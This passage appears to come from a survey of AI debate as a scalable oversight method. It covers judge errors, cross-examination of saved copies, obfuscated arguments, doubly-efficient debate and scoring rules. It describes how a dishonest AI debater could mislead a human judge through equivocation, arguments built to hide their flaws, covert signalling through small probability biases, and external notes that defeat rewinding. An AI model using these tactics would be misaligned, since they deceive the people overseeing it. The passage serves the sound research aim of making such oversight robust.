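
Irving developed this suggestion in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute. A debate method can compensate for random errors in the judge's answers by asking the same question several times, but if the errors are systematic, it has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

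The proposal assumes that the judge makes few errors, but that nobody knows where they are. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. The judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob gets to choose a set of questions on which he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If R(x) = 1 means that question x is in his set, the limit on its size is

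Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If Alice can still win, her conclusion doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular set of questions of that size. With unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when she has an argument that works despite any such set of errors.

An argument in which every leaf must be true fails if Bob can overrule even one leaf, so Alice needs some redundancy. If she has three separate arguments, each enough to establish her conclusion, and Bob can overrule leaves in only two of them, she can concede those two and win with the third. But an honest Alice with only one argument may lose, even though her argument is correct and the judge would have decided every leaf correctly.

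Bob's set may be far too large to write down. UK AISI proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, someone asks Cliff whether he rejects it and then resets him to his saved state, so he can't adapt his answers to how the debate is going. Sampling questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. This could be very hard for Cliff, because he must think out a great deal in advance.

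Choosing μ is a bigger difficulty. It could describe the questions people normally encounter, but trained debaters may bring the judge very different ones. A judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones a debater has learned to seek out.

Measuring errors against ordinary questions could also give Bob too much power. If there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, he can overrule the judge on 10,000 of them, which could include every leaf in Alice's tree. One commenter makes a similar objection using an imaginary judge who can tell whether any computer program will stop. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to a given debate, so Bob could overrule the judge on every relevant program.

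Alternatively, μ could describe the questions that the trained debaters bring to the judge, which researchers can observe. The researchers would still have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about those questions, even though a dishonest debater has an incentive to look for questions the judge gets wrong.

The same commenter asks how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. One reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for comparison in some cases. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its tasks and then lower it slightly. That would show how robust the system can be while still making progress, but the judge's real error rate could be higher than this ε.

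## What if the meaning of a subclaim shifts during the debate?

A judge who decides only one leaf still has to know what it means, and the text that made its meaning clear may be in a part of the argument that the debaters are no longer discussing. In OpenAI's structured debates, a claim and its supporting statements also had to fit into 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found it very difficult to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept in so little space. A phrase that looked straightforward often had several reasonable meanings, and the result could depend on which one the judge had in mind.

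A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice wants to prove Y, which is false, and argues:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Suppose Alice argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two reasonable meanings. In one sense, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and in the other, X implies Y but is false. If Bob challenges whether X is true, Alice says she meant the first sense. If he challenges whether X implies Y, she says she meant the second. She can defend whichever claim he picks, although no single meaning makes both true.

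Changing a subclaim's meaning mid-debate is equivocation. Barnes and colleagues compare it to the "motte and bailey" fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they meant a modest one. The judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

### Nine primes up to 20

In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, one too many. The dispute has narrowed to her claim that there are five primes up to 10. She got five by adding three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Her addition is wrong if "between" includes 5, and her count of two is wrong if it doesn't.

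If Bob says there is only one prime between 5 and 10, Alice can name 5 and 7. If he says she has counted 5 twice, she can reply that she meant only the numbers after 5.

In Barnes and colleagues' worked debate, the honest debater, Bob, avoids this by asking what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and = before he objects. Alice answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The ranges now fit together, so the mistake must be in the count of two, and Bob objects to that. The judge goes through 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and Bob wins the entire debate. If Alice had included 5 in the range, Bob would have objected to the addition.

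When a word has only two possible meanings, Bob can ask Alice which one she means. Ambiguity is more serious when explaining a concept takes more text than the judge can read. Any short explanation then leaves at least two meanings open, so Alice can still wait to see what Bob challenges before choosing one.

### The iceberg's displacement

The meaning of a subclaim shifted in the physics debates. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

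The water doesn't spill. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. More of the ice is now under water, but water has filled the space where the bubble was. So "the iceberg's displacement increases" is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice. The claim would imply a spill only if "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, and in that sense it is false.

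The honest debater could explain that the opponent had used the phrase in one sense to reach the conclusion and was now defending it in another. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, because the explanation is hard to follow and takes up much of the judge's limited attention. They expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement, which are fairly easy for a judge to understand.

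### Questioning a saved copy

Their solution was *cross-examination*. Instead of making an argument, Bob can ask a question of up to 200 characters about something Alice wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing that text. The copy answers in up to 200 characters, without knowing which part of the argument the debaters went on to examine. Bob can then show the question and answer to the judge.

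In the iceberg example, Bob asks whether the displacement counts the ice alone or both the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, he challenges the step from increased displacement to spilled water. If it says both, he challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air in the bubble escapes instead of sinking. If it rejects both readings, he can rephrase the question and, if necessary, show the judge that Alice is being evasive.

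Alice could have her copies vary their answers, but Bob can question about ten of them. If each picks one of two meanings at random, he has a 99.8% chance of getting both answers, and he can then show the judge the contradiction. If the copies answer consistently, he knows which meaning to hold her to. Either way, Alice has to settle what her argument means before she knows where Bob will attack it.

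Alice may still refuse to commit to an answer. If Bob asks her copy whether some claim C is true and it replies that the question is badly framed, he has nothing definite to attack. But if Alice later relies on C, he can show the judge that reply. Barnes and colleagues hope this is enough, since Alice has to say something specific to make an argument, but they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

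Questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. This saves the judge time but lets debaters quote selectively. Suppose an honest Alice words her answer carelessly 5% of the time. If Bob questions ten copies of her, he has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer, and he can show the judge only that one. Showing all ten would be fairer but would take the judge longer to read.

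Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they do not report measurements comparing debates with and without it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also increases the range of questions that a debate can settle. A debate of polynomial length can settle the questions in PSPACE without cross-examination, and Barnes and colleagues show that adding it extends this range to NEXP.

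NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. It resembles NP, but the proofs can be exponentially long. Every question in PSPACE is also in NEXP. Theorists expect NEXP to be larger, though nobody has proved it.

For example, imagine a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries. Nobody could draw it, but a short program can check whether any two given countries share a border. The question is whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. A valid colouring would prove that they are, but it would be too long to write down.

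Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a colouring exists. In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask her for the colours of two neighbouring countries, and she can name any two different colours. Her answers don't have to come from a complete colouring, because Bob can ask about only a tiny fraction of the map.

With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one country and another copy about its neighbour, and neither copy knows what he asked the other. If every copy has a fixed answer for each country, those answers form a complete colouring. Since no valid colouring exists, at least two neighbours have the same colour. Bob asks about those two. The judge sees that the answers match and uses the program to confirm that the countries share a border.

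Answering at random doesn't help Alice. Bob can treat her most common answer for each country as her colouring, which must also contain two neighbours of the same colour. With three colours, the most common answer comes up at least a third of the time, so if Bob questions ten copies about a country, he has a more than 98% chance of getting that answer at least once. He then shows the judge one answer for each of the two neighbours.

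If a valid colouring exists, an honest Alice can choose one before the questioning starts. All her copies then answer from it, so Bob can't find two neighbours with the same colour, however often he asks.

Barnes and colleagues use a version of the halving debate for their argument. In the version described earlier, Alice writes down the computer's entire memory at each midpoint. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can only describe it vaguely. Many exact states that fit her description may follow from the start of the disputed stretch, and many others may lead to its end, even though no state does both. Bob then can't tell which half to challenge.

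Bob can instead ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate about individual bits of memory. Their usual answers together form a complete record of the computation, in which he can trace an error to a single step. The judge needs only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice now gives different values for them, Bob can show that her earlier copies contradict her.

Both arguments assume that Bob knows how the copies would answer, even about an exponentially large object. Barnes and colleagues justify this by treating the debaters as copies of each other with unlimited computing power and the same knowledge. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a short proof that a computer can check quickly with a small chance of error. *Alignment proposals and complexity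 classes*, which classifies debate and other proposals by the questions they can settle, also notes that its results depend on optimal play.

Questioning witnesses separately is also the idea behind *multi-prover interactive proofs*, which can verify answers to any problem in NEXP even if none of the witnesses is honest. But Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that this theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary black box, which is how the theory represents human judgement. UK AISI lists as an open question whether techniques from this field could help bring counterarguments and cross-examination into prover-estimator debate.

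### Fair coins and small biases

Debaters with limited computing power can also benefit from cross-examination. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare protocols for polynomial-time computations. In the halving debate, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. With cross-examination, it grows only with the length of a single question to a human and the logarithm of the number of steps. This is the method from the circuit debate described earlier, in which Bob points out one mistake from everything Alice has written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this "cross-examination", although nobody questions a copy.

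Separate copies also help with chance. In the earlier example, Alice reported a million heads in a row, and Bob couldn't object to any one toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debaters make each random choice together:

1. Alice states a probability, such as a 75% chance that a human rater would say a particular study has a clear flaw.
2. She asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another.
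3. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5.
4. If the result is at most 0.75, the debate continues as though the rater had found a flaw.

The result is random if at least one of the numbers is random, because neither copy sees the other's number before choosing its own. Bob can still dispute the 75%, and if he does, the judge estimates the probability by asking human raters.

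The number of answers the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it may be very large. The constants in the proof require millions of answers even when an error of one percentage point in people's judgements can change the final result by at most one point. A practical version would have to accept much rougher estimates.

The judge also has to allow for small errors in Alice's probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that she can use this allowance to convey information unrelated to the question. She might report slightly higher probabilities to signal one thing and slightly lower ones to signal another, while still winning the debate. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this method of signalling but doesn't rule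 out others. Alice can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### What the copy must not remember

Cross-examination requires the copy to remember nothing that happened after Alice made the statement. Otherwise, it can say that the range includes 5 if Bob challenged the count of primes between 5 and 10, and that the range excludes 5 if he challenged the addition.

The copy does need the earlier text of the debate, because an honest debater may use "displacement" for water in one part of an argument and for air in another, and that text shows which is meant. One can return a language model to the right point in the debate by removing the later messages from its context, the text it reads before answering. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this is more efficient than running several copies throughout the debate.

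Removing the messages isn't enough if the model has stored information elsewhere. Guan and colleagues, who use rewinding as a proof technique, warn that their guarantee fails if a dishonest system has external storage that isn't rewound. An AI agent that keeps notes in a file could record which subclaim Bob chose, and a copy of the agent could read the file.

One commenter on the OpenAI work noticed that a copy might also predict how the debate would go and choose its answer accordingly. This is a danger if Bob's choice is predictable and he makes it before asking his question. In the prime-number debate, he asks first and then chooses his objection based on the answer, so a correct prediction doesn't help Alice.

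### Copies of people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes, one of which was backtracking. If Alice's answer about an earlier statement surprises Bob, the debate returns to the round in which she made that statement. She confirms her answer, and the debate continues from there, with Bob free to make different choices.

Once the debaters finish a debate without backtracking, both could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as committing to those answers at the start. But a debater who is about to lose could keep claiming to be surprised, so the method requires some good faith. The debaters also have to explain their intentions to each other in advance, or they will have to backtrack too often.

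The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both write notes that the judge doesn't see. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed what she meant, he can challenge her answer:

1. Alice's partner reads the debate and notes up to the original statement, and answers the same question.
2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one Alice's partner wrote.
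3. If the guess is correct, Bob's team wins.

If Alice has adapted her answer to the later debate, it should differ from her partner's. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version and expected it to need more work.

Commenters soon found loopholes. Bob's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if the two answers are identical, so a team that expects to lose should issue a challenge. The rules didn't say what happens after a wrong guess, but even an immediate loss wouldn't deter a team that otherwise had less than a 50% chance of winning. A challenge also lets Bob's partner read the whole debate, so Bob could use one just to pass him information. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it up early.

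One commenter suggested using yes-or-no questions and letting Bob win if Alice and her partner gave different answers. Bob could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree. Alice and her partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the wording for one of them would catch this, but only if they couldn't tell which version they had. Bob could also exploit it by asking questions where "yes" helps his case.

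By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler version without the guessing. Alice's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers Bob's questions about that statement, which gives Alice a reason to write clear notes. Barnes and Christiano also dealt with ambiguity in the physics problems by letting debaters ask a "question-definer" what a problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

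### Agreeing without being predictable

Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination might make training unstable. A dishonest Alice wants to keep Bob from predicting what she means, but she also wants all her copies to give the same answer. Bob is a copy of the same model, so anything that helps her copies coordinate may also help him predict their answers.

They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, but they can't agree on a move in secret.

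If both members of a team choose at random, they make different moves two-thirds of the time. They do better by always playing the same move, such as rock, but then the other team can predict it and play paper. The first team should then switch to scissors, the other team to rock, and so on. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither team would want to change.

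This depends on teammates changing their strategies together. If each of the four players could change only their own strategy, choosing at random would be an equilibrium, because no player could do better by switching. But training a model changes all its copies at once, so both teammates could switch to rock together. The debaters might then keep changing strategies during training without settling on one.

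An honest debater with a sound argument doesn't need to be unpredictable, because all its copies can give the same true answer and Bob gains nothing by knowing it in advance. The instability therefore seems most likely when a debater has to defend a wrong answer, or when neither side has an argument that can withstand questioning.

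## What if neither debater can find the false part?

Cross-examination makes Alice commit to a meaning, but Bob still has to know which of her statements is false. Sometimes he is certain that her conclusion is wrong but can't tell where her argument fails. If Alice doesn't know either, questioning copies of her doesn't help him. Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020 and reported that they had no solution.

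An obfuscated argument is a large argument that a few false steps make invalid. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can feasibly find the false steps. The opponent can honestly say only that any one step has a small chance of being false. OpenAI's rules at the time treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues had already noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule with an argument too big for either side to understand.

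### A number with a hidden factor

Their simplest example is about prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a large number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, and this calculation doesn't involve its factors, 7 and 13. In their version of the example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable test of the same kind. Finding the factors is much harder. Nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption relies on this.

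Suppose the debate is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Bob says it is composite. He shows that it fails a fast primality test and proves that any number that fails the test is composite. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. She chooses the intervals so that, as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to contain one.

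If all ten claims were true, the number would be prime, because a composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root. Bob's test shows that the number is composite, so one of the claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob picks an interval, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones, and they continue for about 300 rounds until one candidate is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that candidate, finds a remainder, and rules for Alice. Bob's chance of guessing correctly in every round is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

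If Bob could reliably name the false interval, those 300 choices would lead him to a factor, and he would have a fast way to factor numbers like RSA-2048. No such method is known, and skill at debating can't make up for that.

Alice can copy Bob's complaint by saying that her argument is sound, so at least one step of his proof must be wrong, though she can't tell which. Each debater now has an argument that the other can't refute, even though a small fraction of Alice's steps are false and all of Bob's are true.

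Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor means very little. One commenter asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of Bob's proof. The judge probably could for a short textbook proof, but sound and flawed arguments can be harder to tell apart in other cases, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

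### Eight false leaves in a million

An argument doesn't have to be nearly as large as the factoring one for guessing to fail. Suppose Alice's argument has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves, her conclusion needs all of them to be true, and eight are false. A Bob who knew where they were could reach one in 20 halvings. A Bob who has to guess is equally likely to end at any leaf, so his chance of reaching a false one is

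8 / 2²⁰ = 1 / 2¹⁷ = 1 / 131,072.

A judge who decided 100 such debates a day would see a false leaf about once every three and a half years. Alice would win all the other debates, even though the judge would have been right about every leaf.

Repeating the debate until it reaches a false leaf would take about 131,072 attempts on average, and with that many leaf checks the judge could check an eighth of the tree. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do this much checking doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look through them for mistakes.

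### How doubt spreads through the tree

These arguments spread the doubt about one certain error across many statements. In the simplest case, each false claim splits into two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and both seem equally likely to be false. After another split, the error could be in any of four subclaims. With each further split, the debaters have less reason to doubt any particular subclaim, but they remain certain that the argument contains an error.

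| Rounds of splitting | Leaves | Chance that a given leaf is false | Chance that some leaf is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 100% |

In the last row, an honest Bob has to agree that any leaf the judge asks about is almost certainly true. Exactly one leaf is false, so the leaves are not independent. A judge who treated them as independent and multiplied their probabilities would give the whole argument a 37% chance of being right. Bob knows the chance is zero, but he can't show this with any single leaf.

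Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this kind for every physics problem they had been studying. Their examples include an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the mistakes without going through every statement, because at the early splits it was unclear which half of the tree contained the error. A commenter noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater assigned the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

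They credit Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier, since the theory already implied that good play could require an infeasible amount of computing. Their new point was that people could often create the problem in ordinary language. It isn't clear how often. When the commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. It also suggested that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, in which case AI models might use it better.

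Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from these results that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. This seems plausible, because the strategy wins and doesn't require a debater to know where the flaw is. But the OpenAI debaters were people, so their experience doesn't show that training would lead AI systems to the same strategy.

### Why a sound argument can look the same

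The judge can't solve the problem by refusing to trust long arguments, because true conclusions may need long arguments too. Suppose Alice is now the honest debater, and her argument is so long that nobody can check all of it. Bob says it must contain a flaw somewhere, but he can't find it. Alice says the risk of a flaw is small enough to trust the argument, and Bob says it isn't. The judge would see the same disagreement if the argument were obfuscated. To stop a dishonest Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument, the judge would have to distrust arguments that nobody has refuted, and then an honest Alice could lose with a sound one.

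The honest physics trees described earlier had about 30 statements each, so a single leaf can settle little of the argument. Another honest tree, which was about three icebergs, had more than 20 statements, but only one of its branches had reached a leaf.

Suppose the judge starts with no preference between Alice and Bob, examines the leaf they disagree about most, and becomes certain that it is true. Alice gave it a probability of 100% and Bob gave it 96%, so the evidence favours Alice by a ratio of only 1 to 0.96. The judge's confidence in her should rise from 50% to 51%. Finding any other leaf true should raise it by less, because the debaters' probabilities for those leaves are even closer.

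Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might identify the dishonest arguments, but honest arguments can also have two of the features they considered. An honest argument doesn't have to follow the reasoning by which the debater reached the conclusion, and the honest physics arguments were often long and dependent on every step.

An honest Alice would be in a much better position if she could convince the judge that a competent opponent would have found any flaw in her argument. Bob's failure to find one would then support the argument, as in the primality proof. But a competent opponent might miss a flaw in her argument, or Alice may not know whether one would. Even if she does know, she may know it only from having seen many similar arguments, and have no way to explain that to the judge.

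### Could the debaters argue about it?

A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This might work for factoring, where Bob can explain why the false interval is hard to find. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the reasons would always be easy to defend. One example is the physicist who only has a feeling that an approach will get messy. An argument can cause trouble even if it doesn't fool the expert, because the expert may be unable to explain to the judge what is suspicious about it.

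A dishonest Bob could also accuse a sound argument of being obfuscated. The judge would then have to decide whether the argument really is hard to check or Bob is only pretending it is. This question may be easier than the original one, but there is no guarantee that it is.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* made a more hopeful suggestion in 2024. An obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many leaves, and perhaps this is possible only in certain circumstances that people could learn to recognise. Spreading the error is easy in arguments about factoring, but in other arguments a lie might soon lead to a contradiction. The commenter proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument about the primality test itself to see whether anything prevents it.

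The reply was that weak versions of the problem are probably common. In any task like "find the best X", Alice can offer the best answer she has found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Giving Bob more computing power often solves this, because he can do the extra work and show that her answer isn't the best. One could also give each side the larger share of computing power in turn and see whether the result changes. In factoring, though, a moderate amount of extra work usually achieves nothing, because the gap between having no factor and having one is very wide. Someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with some other feature that a debate could use.

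### What limited debaters can support

The PSPACE and NEXP results described earlier assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have this, but they hoped that AI systems would have compact ways of representing problems that are enormous in human terms, and could unpack only the part the judge needed to see. They later came to think this hope was too optimistic. In their view, if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater could verify with its own resources.

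For debaters limited to polynomial time, this means the class MA, mentioned earlier. A yes-or-no question x belongs to MA if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure M, which may toss coins, such that:

- if the answer is "yes", there is some text w of polynomial length for which M(x, w) accepts with a probability above 2/3;
- if the answer is "no", M(x, w) accepts with a probability below 1/3 for every such w.

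MA stands for Merlin, who supplies the text, and Arthur, who checks it. MA is like NP, except that Arthur may use randomness and sometimes make mistakes. Repeating the check and taking the majority result makes mistakes rare.

An argument therefore has to be short enough for someone to write down and check. Bob's proof that RSA-2048 is composite is short enough. Alice's argument that it is prime looks short at each level, but a complete version would cover more than 10³⁰⁰ candidate factors.

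The limit matters most when an AI system answers a question quickly by using concepts that people don't have. A version of its reasoning that people can follow may be much longer and organised differently, so the system's concepts may not help it find a mistake in that version. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. For these decisions, they think researchers will have to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find reasons to trust what models learn from data.

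The same problem affects the earlier thought experiment in which a person passes subquestions to copies of themselves. If a split includes questions that the model can't answer, the final answer may be wrong, and people may not notice unless they go through the whole tree.

One commenter proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's. If Alice can't point to text that supports a step, Bob can show that the step is unsupported. The person who replied agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and said it was close to how debate might run in practice.

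### Writing the whole argument down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built a theory around such written-out arguments in their 2024 conference paper on *doubly-efficient debate*, in which both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts efficiently. One of their examples is an AI system that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Having experts read every contract the system produces during training would be far too expensive.

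*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this to the career of Robert Moses. He never held elected office, but he drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored the laws didn't realise this, but a second drafter with equal legal knowledge could have pointed to those phrases.

In the theory, a set of instructions M takes T steps to carry out, and some steps ask for a human judgement, such as whether a clause is fair. The debate has only three stages:

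1. Alice writes a complete record of carrying out the instructions, predicting the human answer wherever they ask for one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Here the record takes the place of the circuit that Alice wrote out in the earlier gate-naming debate. If she has followed the instructions, Bob can't name a wrong step. If her final answer is wrong, he can find a mistake without any special insight by carrying out the instructions himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from hers.

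Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if solving a problem without a debate takes time T, the honest debater needs at most a fixed multiple of T log T, which is only slightly more. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with T. The honest debater also wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power, which the original theory guarantees only if the honest debater has unlimited computing power too.

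The guarantee also holds when Alice comes up with the argument herself. She might propose a research plan, justify each part and then carry it out, following instructions to check every justification. Here the guarantee covers questions in NP and, with some further conditions, MA, if the checking procedure can also use people's answers to questions. These are roughly the conclusions that Barnes and Christiano thought limited debaters could support. Alice would have to write out every division in this case instead of using her intervals, because nobody can directly check that a vast interval contains no factor.

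### When people disagree

The simple version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as random and use the method of combined random numbers described earlier. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate improves this, and the honest debater would win a majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

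The result also requires that small changes in people's answers have only limited effects on the conclusion. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of questions people must answer grows with K², so the method saves work only when K is small compared with the square root of T.

To see why this condition matters, suppose a survey records yes-or-no answers from 1,000 people, and each recorded answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The errors change the expected share of "yes" answers by at most one percentage point. But whether the recorded number of "yes" answers is odd or even is practically a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it hardly makes sense to ask for a result that depends so precisely on uncertain answers.

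People take part only in training. When the system is in use, the two debaters still debate, but users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. The debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately on any question that comes up, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit may be too strong a requirement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the approach to protocols with a single debater.

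### What the complete record costs

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, so Alice has to write the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob has to check it, but the judge reads very little of it.

According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a standard assumption in computer science implies that the human version is at most polynomially longer than the AI system's own reasoning, but that can still be far too long. If the system needs a million steps and the human version needs the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. A quick judgement that the system learned from its training data could be even harder to write out, because the human version might be about as long as the data.

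Bringing back recursion would reduce this work. Suppose Alice's reasoning has a million steps, and each expands into a million steps that people can judge. She could write only the short version, let Bob choose one step, and expand only that step. She would then write two million steps instead of a trillion.

But the short version can now contain claims that neither debater knows how to assess. Alice can make a million such claims and get exactly one wrong without knowing which. Bob then has to guess which one is false or expand them all, which removes the benefit of the short version.

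### Testing Alice with a solved problem

The same post explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is only pretending to know her answers. In the factoring debate, he could secretly choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, he can continue the debate about his own number and win by revealing the factor.

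This works only if Alice can't tell Bob's test from the problems in the real debate. If she can, her copy will admit ignorance on the test while she keeps bluffing in the debate. One commenter asked why the copy wouldn't say "I don't know" anyway. The reply was that this should count against Alice if the test problem is as hard as the ones she claims to have solved, but that nobody yet knew how to define "as hard as" usefully.

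Bob also can't always make a problem whose answer he knows. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the task is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can choose an input, compute its output and pose that output as the problem. But if the required output is fixed in advance, as in the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, he can't create a solved example without doing all the work of solving it.

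The post leaves open which problems allow such tests. In later work, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims instead of having to find the false one. Li and colleagues describe this as progress on the obfuscated arguments problem, but only for questions that split into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

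## Does it help if the opponent states probabilities instead of choosing?

An honest Bob may be certain that one of an argument's ten subclaims is false without knowing which. If he has to choose one, he'll probably choose a true one and lose. He could instead say how likely each subclaim is to be true. This helps only if the rules reward him for stating what he believes, and if his probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with his probability for the whole argument.

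### Scoring a probability

Barnes and Christiano noticed that rewarding whoever gives the better-looking answer encourages overconfidence. Suppose a certain kind of statement is true 98% of the time, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest answer looks better whenever the statement is true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

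Their solution is to train debaters to maximise their average score, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. One way to calculate the score is to divide the probability the honest debater gave to the actual outcome by the probability the dishonest debater gave it, then take the base-2 logarithm.

| Outcome | Times in 100 | Honest debater gave it | Dishonest debater gave it | Honest debater's score each time | Total |
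|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | 98 | 98% | 99.99% | −0.03 | −2.8 |
| The statement is false | 2 | 2% | 0.01% | +7.6 | +15.3 |

The honest debater loses 98 times by a tiny margin, wins twice by a large one, and finishes about 12 points ahead. A rule like this is a *proper scoring rule*, so a debater maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes.

Scoring alone doesn't expose an obfuscated argument. In the earlier argument with about a million leaves, one of them false, Alice says the whole argument is sound and Bob is certain that it isn't. But Bob still gives any particular leaf a 99.9999% chance of being true. If Alice gives it the same probability, they get the same score whatever the judge finds.

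### Probabilities that fit together

Barnes and Christiano also have debaters state each probability conditional on the earlier answers, as in their example of two statements that can't both be true. This lets Bob express what he knows about the ten subclaims. The first has a 9/10 chance of being true. If it is true, the false one is among the other nine, so the second has a chance of 8/9. The third then has a chance of 7/8, and so on. If the first nine are all true, the tenth must be false. The chance that all ten are true is therefore

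9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

Multiplying ten separate probabilities of 90% would have given 35%. Conditional probabilities let Bob say that each subclaim is probably true but that they can't all be true.

### The prover and the estimator

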